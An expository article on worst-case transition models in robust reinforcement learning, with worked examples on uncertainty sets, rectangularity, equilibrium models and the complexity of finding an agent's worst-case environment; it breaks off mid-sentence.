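# Worst-case transition models from robust reinforcement learning as test environments

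## Transition models, distribution shift and worst-case testing

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns how to behave in an environment by acting and collecting rewards. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which describes a series of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Operations researchers developed it in the 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing inventories. The model assumes that the environment's response to each action is known. In practice, people estimate those responses from data or build them into a simulator, then deploy the agent in an environment that responds a little differently.

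A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model with a set of them, and an agent's score is its average return under the model in the set that makes that return lowest. This worst-case model is a complete environment, so researchers can run an agent in it as a test. How informative the result is about changes the agent could really meet depends on how they chose the set and what they wanted the score for.

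### A robot on a slippery floor

Suppose a robot has to cross two slippery tiles to reach a door. It can be in one of four *states*: on the first tile, on the second tile, at the door, or fallen over. On either tile it has two *actions*, walking and creeping. Walking moves it one tile forward with probability 0.95 and makes it fall with probability 0.05. A fall ends the attempt. Creeping never causes a fall, but half the time the robot stays where it is. The *reward* is 1 on reaching the door and 0 at every other step. A *policy* π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "always walk" or "always creep". The *transition model*, or kernel, is a table P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability that the next state is s′ when the robot takes action a in state s.

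To score a policy one adds up its rewards, shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, writes the expected discounted return as

$$R(\pi,P)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

With γ = 0.9, a robot that reaches the door on its second step earns 0.9, and one that needs three steps earns 0.81. The *value function* v(s) is the same expectation for a robot that starts in state s. For the creeping policy on the second tile, v = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × v, since the robot reaches the door half the time and is still on the second tile one step later the other half. This gives v = 0.909, and the same reasoning gives 0.744 from the first tile. The walking policy is worth 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.812 from the first tile, so walking is better on this floor.

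Now somebody mops the floor, which raises the chance of a fall on each tile to 0.15. Walking is worth only 0.650 from the first tile, while creeping is still worth 0.744. Only P has changed; the robot, its policy, its sensors and the reward are the same. A *dynamics shift* is a difference of this kind between the transition model in training and the one in testing or use.

### Which part of the interaction changed

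Many other things could go wrong for the robot. A smeared camera changes what it observes. A new owner may care more about speed than about arrival, which changes the reward. Somebody may set the robot down on the second tile, which changes the starting state. The return is the average of v(s) over starting states, so this changes the weights in the average but does not change v.

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, separate five sources of shift: the starting states, the observations, how the system carries out the policy, the transition dynamics and the rewards. They object, with some justification, that authors call a method robust to "distributional shift" after testing one or two of these. In published benchmarks and in their own grid-world experiments with three standard learning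 algorithms, the ranking of methods depended on which component changed, and no method ranked first for all of them. They also point out that unfamiliar data can appear without any change in the environment, because a newly trained policy can reach states that its training data barely covered.

These categories partly overlap. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark of robust learning algorithms, lists "action shift", in which something perturbs or replaces the executed action, separately from dynamics shift. But if a faulty motor makes the robot walk one time in ten when it chose to creep, the transition model can include the fault. The new row for creeping is nine tenths of the old row plus one tenth of the row for walking. Changing P alone can't represent a smeared camera, because the floor behaves as before and the robot only misjudges where it is.

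Even among changes to the dynamics, robustness to one is weak evidence of robustness to another. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports tests of a trained agent under kinematic changes, which alter how a simulated body can move, and morphological changes, which alter how it is built. The agent was more sensitive to morphological changes, losing 42.1% of its performance at the mildest of three levels.

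### Uncertainty sets and the worst case

Suppose the owner does not know how slippery the floor will be. The table with falls at 0.05 is the *nominal model*, the best estimate or the one the robot trained on. Around it the owner draws an *uncertainty set*, the collection of transition models that count as possible. A simple recipe in Grand-Clément's notes admits every model whose entries all lie within a distance ε of the nominal model P̂:

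$$\mathcal{P}=\{P:\ |P(s,a,s')-\hat P(s,a,s')|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for all } s,a,s'\}.$$

The limit ε is the *radius*, and it can vary between entries depending on how much data supports each estimate. In the floor example, the owner completely trusts the figures for creeping and uses a radius of 0.1 for walking. The chances of a fall on the two tiles, p₁ and p₂, can then each range from 0 to 0.15.

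The *robust return* of a policy is the minimum of its return over the set:

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P).$$

Always walking returns 0.9(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is smallest when both probabilities are 0.15, so its robust return is 0.650. A member of the set that attains the minimum is a *worst-case model* for that policy, and the value function under it gives the *robust value* of each state. Grand-Clément proves that such a model exists whenever the set is compact, which here means closed and bounded. It may not be unique, because transitions in states that the policy never visits don't affect the return. Two worst-case models can therefore describe quite different environments, and some features of a worst-case model may have nothing to do with what makes the policy fail.

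It matters, too, whether a bad choice in one place limits the choices elsewhere. On the floor as described, p₁ puts no constraint on p₂. A set with this freedom is *s-rectangular*: it is a Cartesian product of separate sets, one for each state,

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s}\mathcal{P}_s .$$

If the transitions are also free for each action within a state, the set is *sa-rectangular*:

$$\mathcal{P}=\prod_{s,a}\mathcal{P}_{sa}.$$

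*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey by Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), shows the difference between sa-rectangular, s-rectangular and non-rectangular sets by adding constraints to one small example. When three unknown probabilities vary freely, the set is sa-rectangular. If one action's probability must be twice that of another action in the same state, the set is only s-rectangular, and if a probability in a second state is tied to these, it is no longer rectangular. The robot's floor would also be non-rectangular if a leaking pipe held only enough water for one tile, because one tile being wet would mean the others were dry. Rectangular sets make the minimum much easier to compute, but they include combinations of unfavourable probabilities that may never occur together.

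### Where the idea came from

Researchers have worried about uncertainty in the transition table for nearly as long as the theory of Markov decision processes has existed. Edward Silver wrote a technical report about it at MIT, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards* (1963). Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated the problem as a game and gave algorithms for the policy that does best in the worst case and for the one that does best in the most favourable case. They also gave a Bayesian version that puts probabilities on the unknown table. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the possible tables by linear inequalities and gave further algorithms for the worst-case problem.

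The modern form dates from two papers published in 2005. In one of them, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui observed that optimal policies can be very sensitive to transition probabilities, which people often estimate badly. They drew their sets of possible transition probabilities from statistical confidence regions, and showed that for such sets finding a robust policy takes little extra computation. In an early application, *Robust Dynamic Routing of Aircraft under Uncertainty*, Nilim, El Ghaoui and Duong used the approach to route aircraft around storms.

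Iyengar (2005) reached similar results independently and made the independence condition central, calling it "rectangularity", a term he took from the economists Epstein and Schneider. In the full report behind that paper, *Robust dynamic programming* (2002), he credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with the efficient computations but argues that they had not justified their recursion, because it characterises the robust value only if rectangularity holds. He also faults the earlier authors for never explaining how to construct the set. That seems a little unfair to White and Eldeib, who at least recommended their inequalities for expressing statistical confidence limits.

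All this work grew out of estimation error, where one true transition table generated the data but the data determine it only roughly. If someone mops the floor after the robot has finished training, the true table changes. The same mathematics applies to both cases only if one is careful about where the uncertainty set comes from.

### Training for the worst case and testing in it

Two optimisation problems share this machinery, and people easily run them together. Robust training looks for a policy:

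$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P).$$

Testing holds the policy fixed and looks only for the model:

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}R(\pi,P),\qquad \pi\ \text{fixed}.$$

Testing a fixed policy against worst-case transitions is the inner problem of robust policy optimization, and the founding papers already treated it separately. The conference version of Nilim and El Ghaoui's work, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, gives one recursion for finding the best robust policy and another for evaluating how uncertainty affects a given policy.

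On the slippery floor, robust training selects creeping, which guarantees 0.744, while testing the walker gives a worst case of 0.650. It is a mistake to test another agent with the model that comes out of robust training, because that model may not be the worst one for that agent. Robust training is often described as a game between the agent and an adversary, "nature", who picks the transitions. The solution is a pair in which the policy is best for the model and the model is worst for the policy. The adversary's half of the pair is an *equilibrium model*. For example, when the fall probability is 0.10 on both tiles, creeping is the best policy. A creeping robot never risks a fall, so this model is as bad for it as any other in the set, and the pair is an equilibrium. The walker earns 0.729 in this model, so a tester who reused it would overstate the walker's worst-case performance, which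 is only 0.650.

A test environment normally keeps one transition model throughout, but an adversary could also choose new transition probabilities each time the agent returns to the same state and action. Iyengar proved that, under rectangularity, this freedom does not help the adversary against a policy that depends only on the current state. But if the model stays fixed, an agent with memory can learn from its first few transitions which floor it is on and adjust, so its score in a constantly changing environment may be too low.

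### What a test score is for

The most ambitious use of a worst-case score is as a *lower bound on performance*. If the real transition model lies in the set, the agent's real expected return cannot fall below the minimum over the set. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2010) build the set from an observation history so that it contains the unknown parameters with probability 1 − β. The policy they compute then achieves at least its worst-case performance with that confidence. The same argument applies to any fixed policy.

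The bound depends on two demanding conditions. First, the set must contain the model the agent will meet, and data from a dry floor give no confidence that it covers a wet one. Second, the tester must have found the true minimum over the set, or a number known to lie below it. If the search stops before reaching the minimum, the set still contains a worse environment than the one it found, so the reported score is not a lower bound. Even a valid bound applies only to the average score, so the walker's 0.650 is compatible with a robot that falls in 28% of its attempts.

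To establish a *discovered failure*, a tester needs only one transition model in which the agent fails, and need not show that this model is the worst. The tester also needs a reason to think the model could occur and some sign that another policy would have done better in it. *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-step example of why ordinary testing can miss such cases. One of the example's states has probability zero in the training model. If the dynamics can deviate by more than 0.02, the best action in training is no longer the robust choice. Two learning methods designed for robustness, each with 20,000 interactions in the training environment, still went wrong under large deviations because they never visited that state.

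The third use is *ranking agents*, where the size of the worst-case score hardly matters as long as the order carries over to the conditions of use. In the floor example, walking beats creeping while the fall probability on both tiles stays below about 0.091 and loses above it, so the radius alone can decide the winner. Each agent's minimum may also come from a different environment, in which case the agents are not being compared under the same conditions. Li and colleagues found mildly encouraging evidence in a small example, where the robust policy also earned more on average under large deviations drawn at random. One toy problem is not enough to show that rankings carry over, so a tester who wants a ranking needs results from several agents under several shifts that nobody tuned against any of them.

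Theoretical work gives exact worst-case values for small problems, while experiments with adversaries in simulators and learned models find failures in larger problems. Evidence on whether those failures and rankings carry over to other settings comes from experiments that select environments by how much better an agent could have done, benchmarks with changes fixed in advance, such as gravity raised by 20%, and trials on physical robots.

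## Theory: finding the worst transition model for a given agent

For rectangular sets, finding the worst transition model is the same kind of problem as finding a good policy, even though a model has many more entries than a policy. Once the agent's policy is fixed, only the adversary who picks the transition probabilities has decisions left to make, and those decisions form an ordinary Markov decision process. Standard algorithms for finding good policies can therefore also search for the worst model.

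### The adversary's decision problem

Grand-Clément constructs this second process for a policy π and a compact s-rectangular set. It has the same states as the original. In state s, the adversary chooses P_s from the set 𝒫_s as its action, which fixes the next-state probabilities for every action the agent might take there. The agent then follows π, so the process moves to s′ with probability Σₐ π(s,a)P(s,a,s′), and the adversary receives the negative of the agent's expected reward. Against the robot that always walks across the slippery floor, the adversary chooses only the probability of a fall on each tile, from 0 to 0.15.

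A policy for the adversary consists of one choice for each state. Together, these choices form a complete transition model, so the adversary's policies are exactly the members of the uncertainty set. This depends on the set being s-rectangular, which means that the adversary's choice in one state never restricts its choice in another, just as an agent's action in one state never restricts its actions elsewhere. Grand-Clément proves that the value of each adversary policy is minus the value of π in the corresponding model, so the adversary's best policy is the agent's worst-case model.

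A discounted Markov decision process has a policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state. Because the adversary's problem is such a process, a single fixed transition model is worst for the agent wherever it starts. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026), which trains agents against adversarial dynamics, proves the same existence result and uses it to justify alternating between improving the agent's policy and finding the worst model for it.

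*Robust Markov Decision Process* (Goyal and Grand-Clément, 2018) considers sets of transition models in which every row of the transition table is a mixture, with known weights, of r underlying distributions. The adversary chooses each of these distributions separately, rather than making a separate choice for each state. Finding the worst model again means solving a Markov decision process, this time with r states, in which the adversary's actions are the original states.

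### Computing the worst-case model

The worst-case Bellman equation takes the minimum, over the set, of the expected reward on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands:

$$v(s)=\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\sum_a \pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

The equation has exactly one solution, v^π, the robust value of the policy. A worst-case model is one that attains the minimum in every state at once. In principle, minimising within one state only requires moving probability towards next states with a low reward plus future value, as far as the radius allows. The speed of this computation depends on the distance that defines the set. The set doesn't need to be convex, because the objective is linear in P and adding all mixtures of the set's members would therefore leave the minimum unchanged.

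*Value iteration* starts with any guess v⁰, puts it into the right-hand side, takes the result as the next guess and repeats. Each sweep shrinks the largest error across states by at least the factor γ:

$$\|v^\pi-v^t\|_\infty\le\gamma^t\,\|v^\pi-v^0\|_\infty .$$

Cutting the guaranteed error to a tenth takes 22 sweeps with a discount factor of 0.9 and 230 with 0.99. *Policy iteration* instead starts from a guessed model. It computes the agent's exact values in that model, picks the probabilities that minimise the right-hand side given those values, and repeats with the new model. Grand-Clément gives the same geometric rate for it.

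*Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger result on policy iteration for sets that limit the change in each entry of the table. For a constant discount factor, the number of arithmetic operations grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and doesn't depend on how many digits the probabilities have. The proof starts with the tester's case, where the agent has no choices left, and then extends to robust training. An earlier paper claimed a polynomial bound, but Asadi and colleagues point out that the technique it cited doesn't give one, because translating the problem into a game can require exponentially many actions.

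A tester usually wants the model as well as the number, and reading a model off an approximate value function magnifies the error. If every entry of vᵗ is within ε of the robust value, and P attains the minimum with vᵗ on the right-hand side, then

$$\|v^\pi-v^{\pi,P}\|_\infty\le\frac{2\varepsilon\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

The multiplier is 18 at a discount factor of 0.9 and 198 at 0.99. At 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the values could therefore produce an environment in which the agent does almost 2 units better than in the true worst case.

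When a search for the worst model stops early, the agent's return in the recovered model is never below the robust value, though it may be above it. Value iteration can also give a lower bound. Its update preserves order, meaning that larger inputs never produce smaller outputs, so if rewards are never negative and the first guess is zero everywhere, every later guess stays at or below the robust value. A tester who needs a guaranteed lower bound on performance should report the iterate and compare it with the agent's return in the recovered model to see how loose the bound may be.

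### A fast agent and a safe agent

Suppose a task has one working state and one failed state. In the working state, the agent can take a "fast" action, which earns 1 per step and causes permanent failure with probability 0.1, or a "safe" action, which earns 0.6 per step and causes permanent failure with probability 0.03. The agent collects the reward for a step even if that step ends in failure, but earns nothing after failure. The true failure probability may be from 0.05 to 0.2 for the fast action and from 0.02 to 0.04 for the safe one. The discount factor is 0.9.

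An agent that always takes an action with reward r and failure probability p is worth

$$v=r+0.9(1-p)v=\frac{r}{1-0.9(1-p)}.$$

In the nominal model, the always-fast agent is worth 5.26 and the always-safe agent 4.72. Policy iteration starts from this model to find the fast agent's worst case. Continuing is worth 5.26 and failing is worth 0, so the adversary raises the failure probability to its limit of 0.2. This lowers the agent's value to 3.57. Failure is still the worse outcome, so the search stops. The same reasoning gives the safe agent a worst-case value of 4.41, so the ranking of the two agents reverses.

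Value iteration takes longer to compute the worst-case value, but no longer to find the worst-case model. The minimising failure probability is 0.2 from the second sweep onwards. Starting from zero, the value estimates are 1, 1.72, 2.24 and 2.61 after the first four sweeps, and 3.44 after ten. The general error bound guarantees only that this last estimate is within 1.25 of the correct value, while the actual error is 0.13. The bound covers the worst case, so it is far too pessimistic for a task this simple.

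A tester might save effort by building one adversarial environment, against the fast agent, and running both agents in it. That environment also needs a failure probability for the safe action, which the search doesn't determine. The always-fast policy never takes the safe action, so the terms for that action vanish from the Bellman equation, and any value from 0.02 to 0.04 satisfies it. The safe agent could score anywhere from 4.41 to 5.08 depending on the value used, although the model is a worst case for the fast agent whichever value is used. Building the environment against the safe agent is even riskier, because it leaves the fast action's failure probability undetermined across a wide range.

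| Failure probability (fast, safe) | Always fast | Always safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal: 0.10, 0.03 | 5.26 | 4.72 |
| A worst case for fast: 0.20, 0.02 | 3.57 | 5.08 |
| A worst case for safe: 0.05, 0.04 | 6.90 | 4.41 |
| A worst case for both: 0.20, 0.04 | 3.57 | 4.41 |

The second and third models are each a worst case for one of the two agents, and the agent that scores higher in one scores lower in the other. An environment built against one agent can be unusually easy for another, so a comparison in a single such environment is biased against the agent it was built against. To compare guarantees, the tester has to run a separate search for each agent. The tester can also check these searches by running every agent in every other agent's worst model, which takes little extra compute. If an agent scores below the minimum that its own search found, that search failed.

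### Can one environment serve for everyone?

Making the unused actions as bad as possible too, as the last row of the table suggests, works here only because failure is the worse outcome for both agents. It would not work in a corridor that ends in a fork, where a sloping floor carries a robot to the left with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, if one robot can get through only on the left and another only on the right. The worst model for the first robot gives it a 30% chance of getting through and the second a 70% chance, so no model in the set is worst for both. The worst next state depends on what the agent will do when it gets there. In sa-rectangular sets the adversary can minimise each row separately, but Grand-Clément points out that the minimising rows still depend on the value function, so he does not claim that one model is worst for every policy.

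Yan Li (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves a stronger result for finite sets. If every policy, including those that randomise, has exactly one worst model, then that model is the same for all of them, and the robust problem reduces to an ordinary Markov decision process. The proof relies on continuity. Gradually changing the action probabilities turns any policy into any other, and the returns change gradually too, so the worst model cannot switch from A to B without passing through a policy for which A and B tie. For example, an agent that chooses the fast action about 12% of the time scores 4.72 in both the second and third models in the table. The second model is worse for agents that choose the fast action more often, and the third is worse for those that choose it less often.

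Experiments with trained agents also show that the worst model changes as the agent changes. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) search for the worst model for the current policy, train a new agent in it, combine that agent with the earlier ones and search again. In one simulated task, a humanoid has to stand up while friction and mass are varied. The worst setting for the initial policy was the same in all ten runs. After one round of training, it had changed in six of them, and in four of those six, one of the two parameters fell from 7.21 to 0.1. Some of these changes could be noise, because each evaluation used a simulated trial. The scores don't resolve this, since the results table gives both 15.81 and 5.67 for what it labels as the same policy in the same model. But the changes are what one would expect, and a tester who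 had kept the first environment would have missed the new weakness in most runs.

The uncertainty set partly determines how arbitrary a borrowed environment is. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-Based S-Rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Si, 2025) gives an inventory example in which a shop orders stock and the adversary controls customer demand. Under an sa-rectangular set, demand can be low after large orders and high after small ones, which Li, Wang and Si consider unrealistic. If demand can't react to the order, the set is s-rectangular, and the worst demand distribution for one ordering rule also applies to every other rule at that stock level. A second shop manager tested in this environment would at least face well-defined conditions, though not the worst ones for that manager.

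### Equilibrium models

Robust training produces a different kind of environment, the equilibrium model. An equilibrium pair of policy and model exists exactly when it makes no difference who has to commit first, the agent or the adversary:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \underbrace{\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P)}_{\text{robust return of }\pi}\;=\;\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \underbrace{\max_{\pi}R(\pi,P)}_{\text{best return possible in }P}.$$

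This equality is called *strong duality*. Grand-Clément proves it for compact, convex, s-rectangular sets, provided the agent may randomise its actions. For compact sa-rectangular sets, it holds without convexity or randomisation. Classical minimax theorems do not give this result directly, because the return isn't concave in the policy or convex in the model. One of his proofs instead applies a minimax theorem to the Bellman update in each state separately, where the expression is linear in both the policy and the model.

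An example from the notes shows how different an equilibrium model can be from an agent's own worst case. An agent tries repeatedly to reach a goal, with a discount factor of 0.5. Its first action succeeds with probability p and earns 1 if it does. Its second action succeeds with probability 1 − p and earns 2. If a try fails, the agent returns to where it started. Both actions share the same p, which can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that always takes the first action earns nothing when p = 0, and one that always takes the second earns nothing when p = 1, so both have a worst case of zero.

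At the equilibrium, p is √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and both of these agents earn 0.845, the most any policy can earn in that model. Testing them there would give no hint that either could fail completely. The policy that guarantees 0.845 takes the first action about 73% of the time and the second otherwise. The equilibrium model is useful for finding the best guarantee any policy could offer, but it is poorly suited to finding the weaknesses of an agent that was not trained to be robust.

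The example also shows why strong duality requires convexity. If p can be only 0 or 1, the set of models is no longer convex. An agent that commits first to a policy that depends only on the current state can still guarantee 0.845. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is p = 1, which limits the agent to 1. These values differ, so no equilibrium model exists. The search for a fixed agent's worst model is unaffected because it doesn't require convexity.

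Practical methods sometimes rely on strong duality where nobody has established it. The equality above motivates the procedure of Zouitine and colleagues, but they acknowledge that the sets they use in their robot simulators aren't rectangular. The procedure found the right worst model after two iterations in a small grid world with wind. On harder tasks, a run can stop at a pair that looks like an equilibrium but isn't the best one, and they report that this seems to happen for a few random seeds.

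### When several models are equally bad

Worst-case models can tie for several reasons, and some ties matter more to a tester than others. Some occur because the agent never takes a certain action, as with the safe action above, and others because it never visits a certain state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, with a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's return is 4.5 under every model in the set, but the value of a state that it never enters ranges from −4.5 to 4.5. If a tester places another agent in that state, the choice between the tied models matters a great deal.

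For rectangular sets, a natural way to resolve the ambiguity about unvisited states is to choose a model that attains the minimum in the worst-case Bellman equation in every state, including those the agent doesn't reach from its usual start. The equation's solution v^π is the lowest of all the worst-case value functions in every state at once, so such a model remains a worst case if the start changes. This choice still leaves the transition probabilities for untaken actions undetermined, because those actions have zero weight in the equation even in states that the agent visits constantly. A tester who publishes an adversarial environment ought to say how they chose those probabilities.

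In other cases the agent experiences the difference between the tied models. In the goal-reaching task, the robust policy earns 0.845 for every p from 0 to 1, so every model is a worst case for it, but only p ≈ 0.73 belongs to an equilibrium. At p = 0, an agent that always took the second action would earn 2, so the robust policy is far from the best response there. A worst model for a robust policy is therefore not necessarily an equilibrium model.

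Ties also cause problems for training methods that repeatedly adjust the policy against its current worst model. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) refutes the claim, made in several earlier papers, that such methods reach the best robust policy for any compact set of models. Its counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and every small change to it raises this cost, even though another policy has a worst-case cost of only 0.1.

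The method can get trapped this way only at a tie, where a policy has more than one worst-case model. Suppose it stops at a policy with a single worst-case model. Policy improvement in one fixed model has no bad stopping points, as long as the agent can start in any state, so the policy must be optimal for that model. No other policy can then have a lower worst-case cost, because its cost in that model would be at least as high. This argument fails at a tie because a change that helps in one of the worst-case models can hurt in another. Kitamura and colleagues show that the guarantee holds if every policy has a unique worst-case model, and they list the case of general s-rectangular sets as an open problem. An adversarially trained agent may therefore be stuck at a policy whose worst-case cost is well above the lowest possible, which is one more reason to test it against its own worst case.

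### When the search becomes intractable

Without rectangularity, the adversary's choices in different states constrain each other, and the Bellman equation no longer gives the minimum over the original set. Finding that minimum can be NP-hard, which means that a fast general algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for a huge family of problems that have no known ones, including many scheduling and routing problems. Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Goh and coauthors that uses the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to decide whether a network of points joined by one-way links has a round trip that visits every point exactly once.

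The reduction turns each of the n points into a state and allows transitions only along the links. The agent has no decisions to make. It starts at one marked state and earns 1 whenever it is there and 0 elsewhere, so the adversary tries to keep it away for as long as possible. The probabilities out of each state always sum to 1, but in this set the probabilities *into* each state must also sum to 1, so the adversary can't choose each row of the table independently. Without this condition, the adversary could often send the agent into a small loop that never returns to the marked state.

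With the condition in place, the average time between visits to the marked point cannot exceed n steps. Irregular return times don't help the adversary either, because discounting makes an early return gain the agent more than an equally late one costs it. The return is therefore never below

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}},$$

and it equals this figure only if the agent comes back after exactly n steps every time. That is possible if and only if the network has a round trip through all its points. With five points and a discount factor of 0.9, the figure is 2.44. An algorithm that could decide whether the worst-case return is as low as 2.44 would also decide whether the round trip exists.

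So the difficulty comes from how the constraints interact, not from non-rectangularity alone. If a non-rectangular set is a short list of models, the tester can evaluate the agent in each one and take the lowest score. Robust training can still be hard in that case, as Yan Li shows with only two models. Li starts from the problem of splitting a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums. At each step, the agent's choice determines in which of the two models the next number is added to its cost. The agent's worst-case cost is the larger of the two totals, so minimizing it means finding the most even split, which is NP-hard.

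A single limit on the total deviation from the nominal model also looks more manageable than many separate constraints. For sets of this type, *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives an algorithm that approximates the worst model for a fixed policy, reaching an error of order γⁿ in a number of iterations proportional to n. Here the worst model differs from the nominal one by a matrix of rank one, so every row shifts along the same direction by a different amount.

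*Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) presents two methods for general convex sets. The first adds random noise to the adversary's gradient steps so that the search can escape local minima. It finds the true worst case but is inefficient. The second is fast and deterministic, but its error grows the further the set is from rectangular. Approximate searches in large simulators likewise find failures but don't provide lower bounds.

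A tester can still get a guaranteed lower bound on the agent's score by ignoring the links between states. As Li, Kuhn and Sutter explain, robust value iteration on a non-rectangular set in effect solves the problem for the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it. The larger set includes every original model, so its minimum is no higher than the true minimum. But the model that attains this minimum may lie outside the original set, in which case the bound still holds but comes from an environment the tester had already ruled out.

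## Theory: how the uncertainty set shapes the worst case

Every search described so far repeatedly takes a state and action and picks the next-state probabilities that give the lowest average value. The result depends on how the uncertainty set measures distance from the nominal model, so two sets that sound about equally cautious can produce very different environments.

Suppose a delivery cart brakes for a mark on the floor. It stops on the mark, one metre past it or two metres past it, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. These next states are worth 10, 5 and 0, counting the reward for the step and the discounted value of everything afterwards, so the nominal mean is 8.0. The adversary picks new probabilities q from the set 𝒫ₛₐ for this state and action to reach

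$$\min_{q\in\mathcal P_{sa}}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\,v(s').$$

In a full computation, the values would change with each sweep. Here they stay fixed so that any difference in the answer comes from the uncertainty set.

### Moving probability from the best state to the worst

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the amount of probability one has to move to turn the first into the second. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) writes the set of radius R as

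$$\mathcal P_{sa}=\Big\{q:\ \tfrac12\sum_{s'}|q(s')-\hat P(s,a,s')|\le R\Big\}.$$

Moving a given amount of probability uses the same amount of radius whichever states it moves between. The adversary therefore takes probability from the most valuable next state and puts it on the least valuable. With a radius of 0.1, the cart's probabilities become (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and the mean falls to 7.0. The loss is the radius R times the gap between the best and worst values, until the best state has no probability left and the adversary has to take it from the second best.

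Other sets limit the Lp norm of the change in each row of the table. Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, give the worst case for a radius β in closed form:

$$q=\hat P(s,a,\cdot)-\beta\,u,\qquad \text{loss}=\beta\,\min_{w}\|v-w\mathbf 1\|_{q'},\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1{q'}=1.$$

The minimum over w measures how spread out the values are, and u is the direction in which that spread grows fastest. Setting p = 1 gives total variation again, with β equal to twice R. For p = 2, each entry of u is proportional to the state's value minus the unweighted average over states, so the adversary moves probability from all the above-average states to all the below-average ones.

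The direction u depends on the values but not on where the agent is or what it does, so the whole table changes by a matrix of rank one. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) call this fact surprising and useful in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*. For p = 1, the resulting environment is the nominal one with an added chance, in every state, of jumping to the state with the lowest value. If a neural network estimated the values, the lowest value among thousands of states may well be an estimation error, and then the jumps lead to a state that isn't especially bad.

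When the actions in a state share one radius β, as in an s-rectangular set, the adversary uses more of it on the actions the agent takes more often. For p = 2, the change to each action's row is proportional to the probability of that action. If an agent picks one action 80% of the time and another 20%, their rows change by 0.97β and 0.24β, and the rows of actions it never takes stay at their nominal values.

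The closed form has a serious defect for testing, because it allows negative probabilities. Suppose the building also has a charging station worth 100, which the cart can't reach in one step. For p = 1 and β = 0.2, the formula lowers the station's probability from zero to −0.1 and gives a mean of −2.0, although no state is worth less than 0. Kumar, Derman and colleagues admit that their set "may include absurd models" and defend it as a convenient approximation for learning. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues instead assume a radius small enough to keep every model valid. But in a large environment most next states have nominal probability zero, so usually no positive radius is small enough. For a single step, the formula never overestimates the worst-case value, because a larger set can only lower the minimum. But a tester can't run an agent in a model with negative probabilities, and so has to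 restore the constraint that rules them out.

### Multiplying probabilities

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* compares the two distributions by ratio instead of by difference:

$$D(q\,\|\,\hat P)=\sum_{s'}q(s')\log\frac{q(s')}{\hat P(s,a,s')}\le\delta .$$

To find the worst case, one adds κ times the divergence to the mean value, sets the derivative with respect to each q(s′) to zero, and solves. As long as the radius is not too large, this gives

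$$q(s')=\hat P(s,a,s')\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{v(s')-\omega}{\kappa}\Big).$$

The constant κ is the *temperature*, and ω makes the probabilities add up to one. *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2024) uses the formula to sample from the KL worst case in a simulator, and describes ω as a threshold. States worth less than ω become more likely, and states worth more become less likely.

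At temperature 10, the cart's three nominal probabilities are multiplied by e⁻¹, e⁻⁰·⁵ and 1, then rescaled to about (0.54, 0.25, 0.21). This gives a mean of 6.64 and a divergence of 0.072. The state worth 5 is below the threshold of 7.36, so it also gains probability, whereas its probability did not change under total variation.

Wang, Gadot and colleagues use one temperature for every state and action, so the radius varies between them. If the cart's three values were 1, 0.5 and 0, temperature 10 would produce a divergence of about 0.0006. A fixed temperature therefore allows large changes where the possible next states differ widely in value and hardly any elsewhere. That may be sensible, but a tester who reports a single KL radius for such an environment describes a different uncertainty set.

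With a fixed radius, the temperature comes from a one-dimensional problem, which Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, state as

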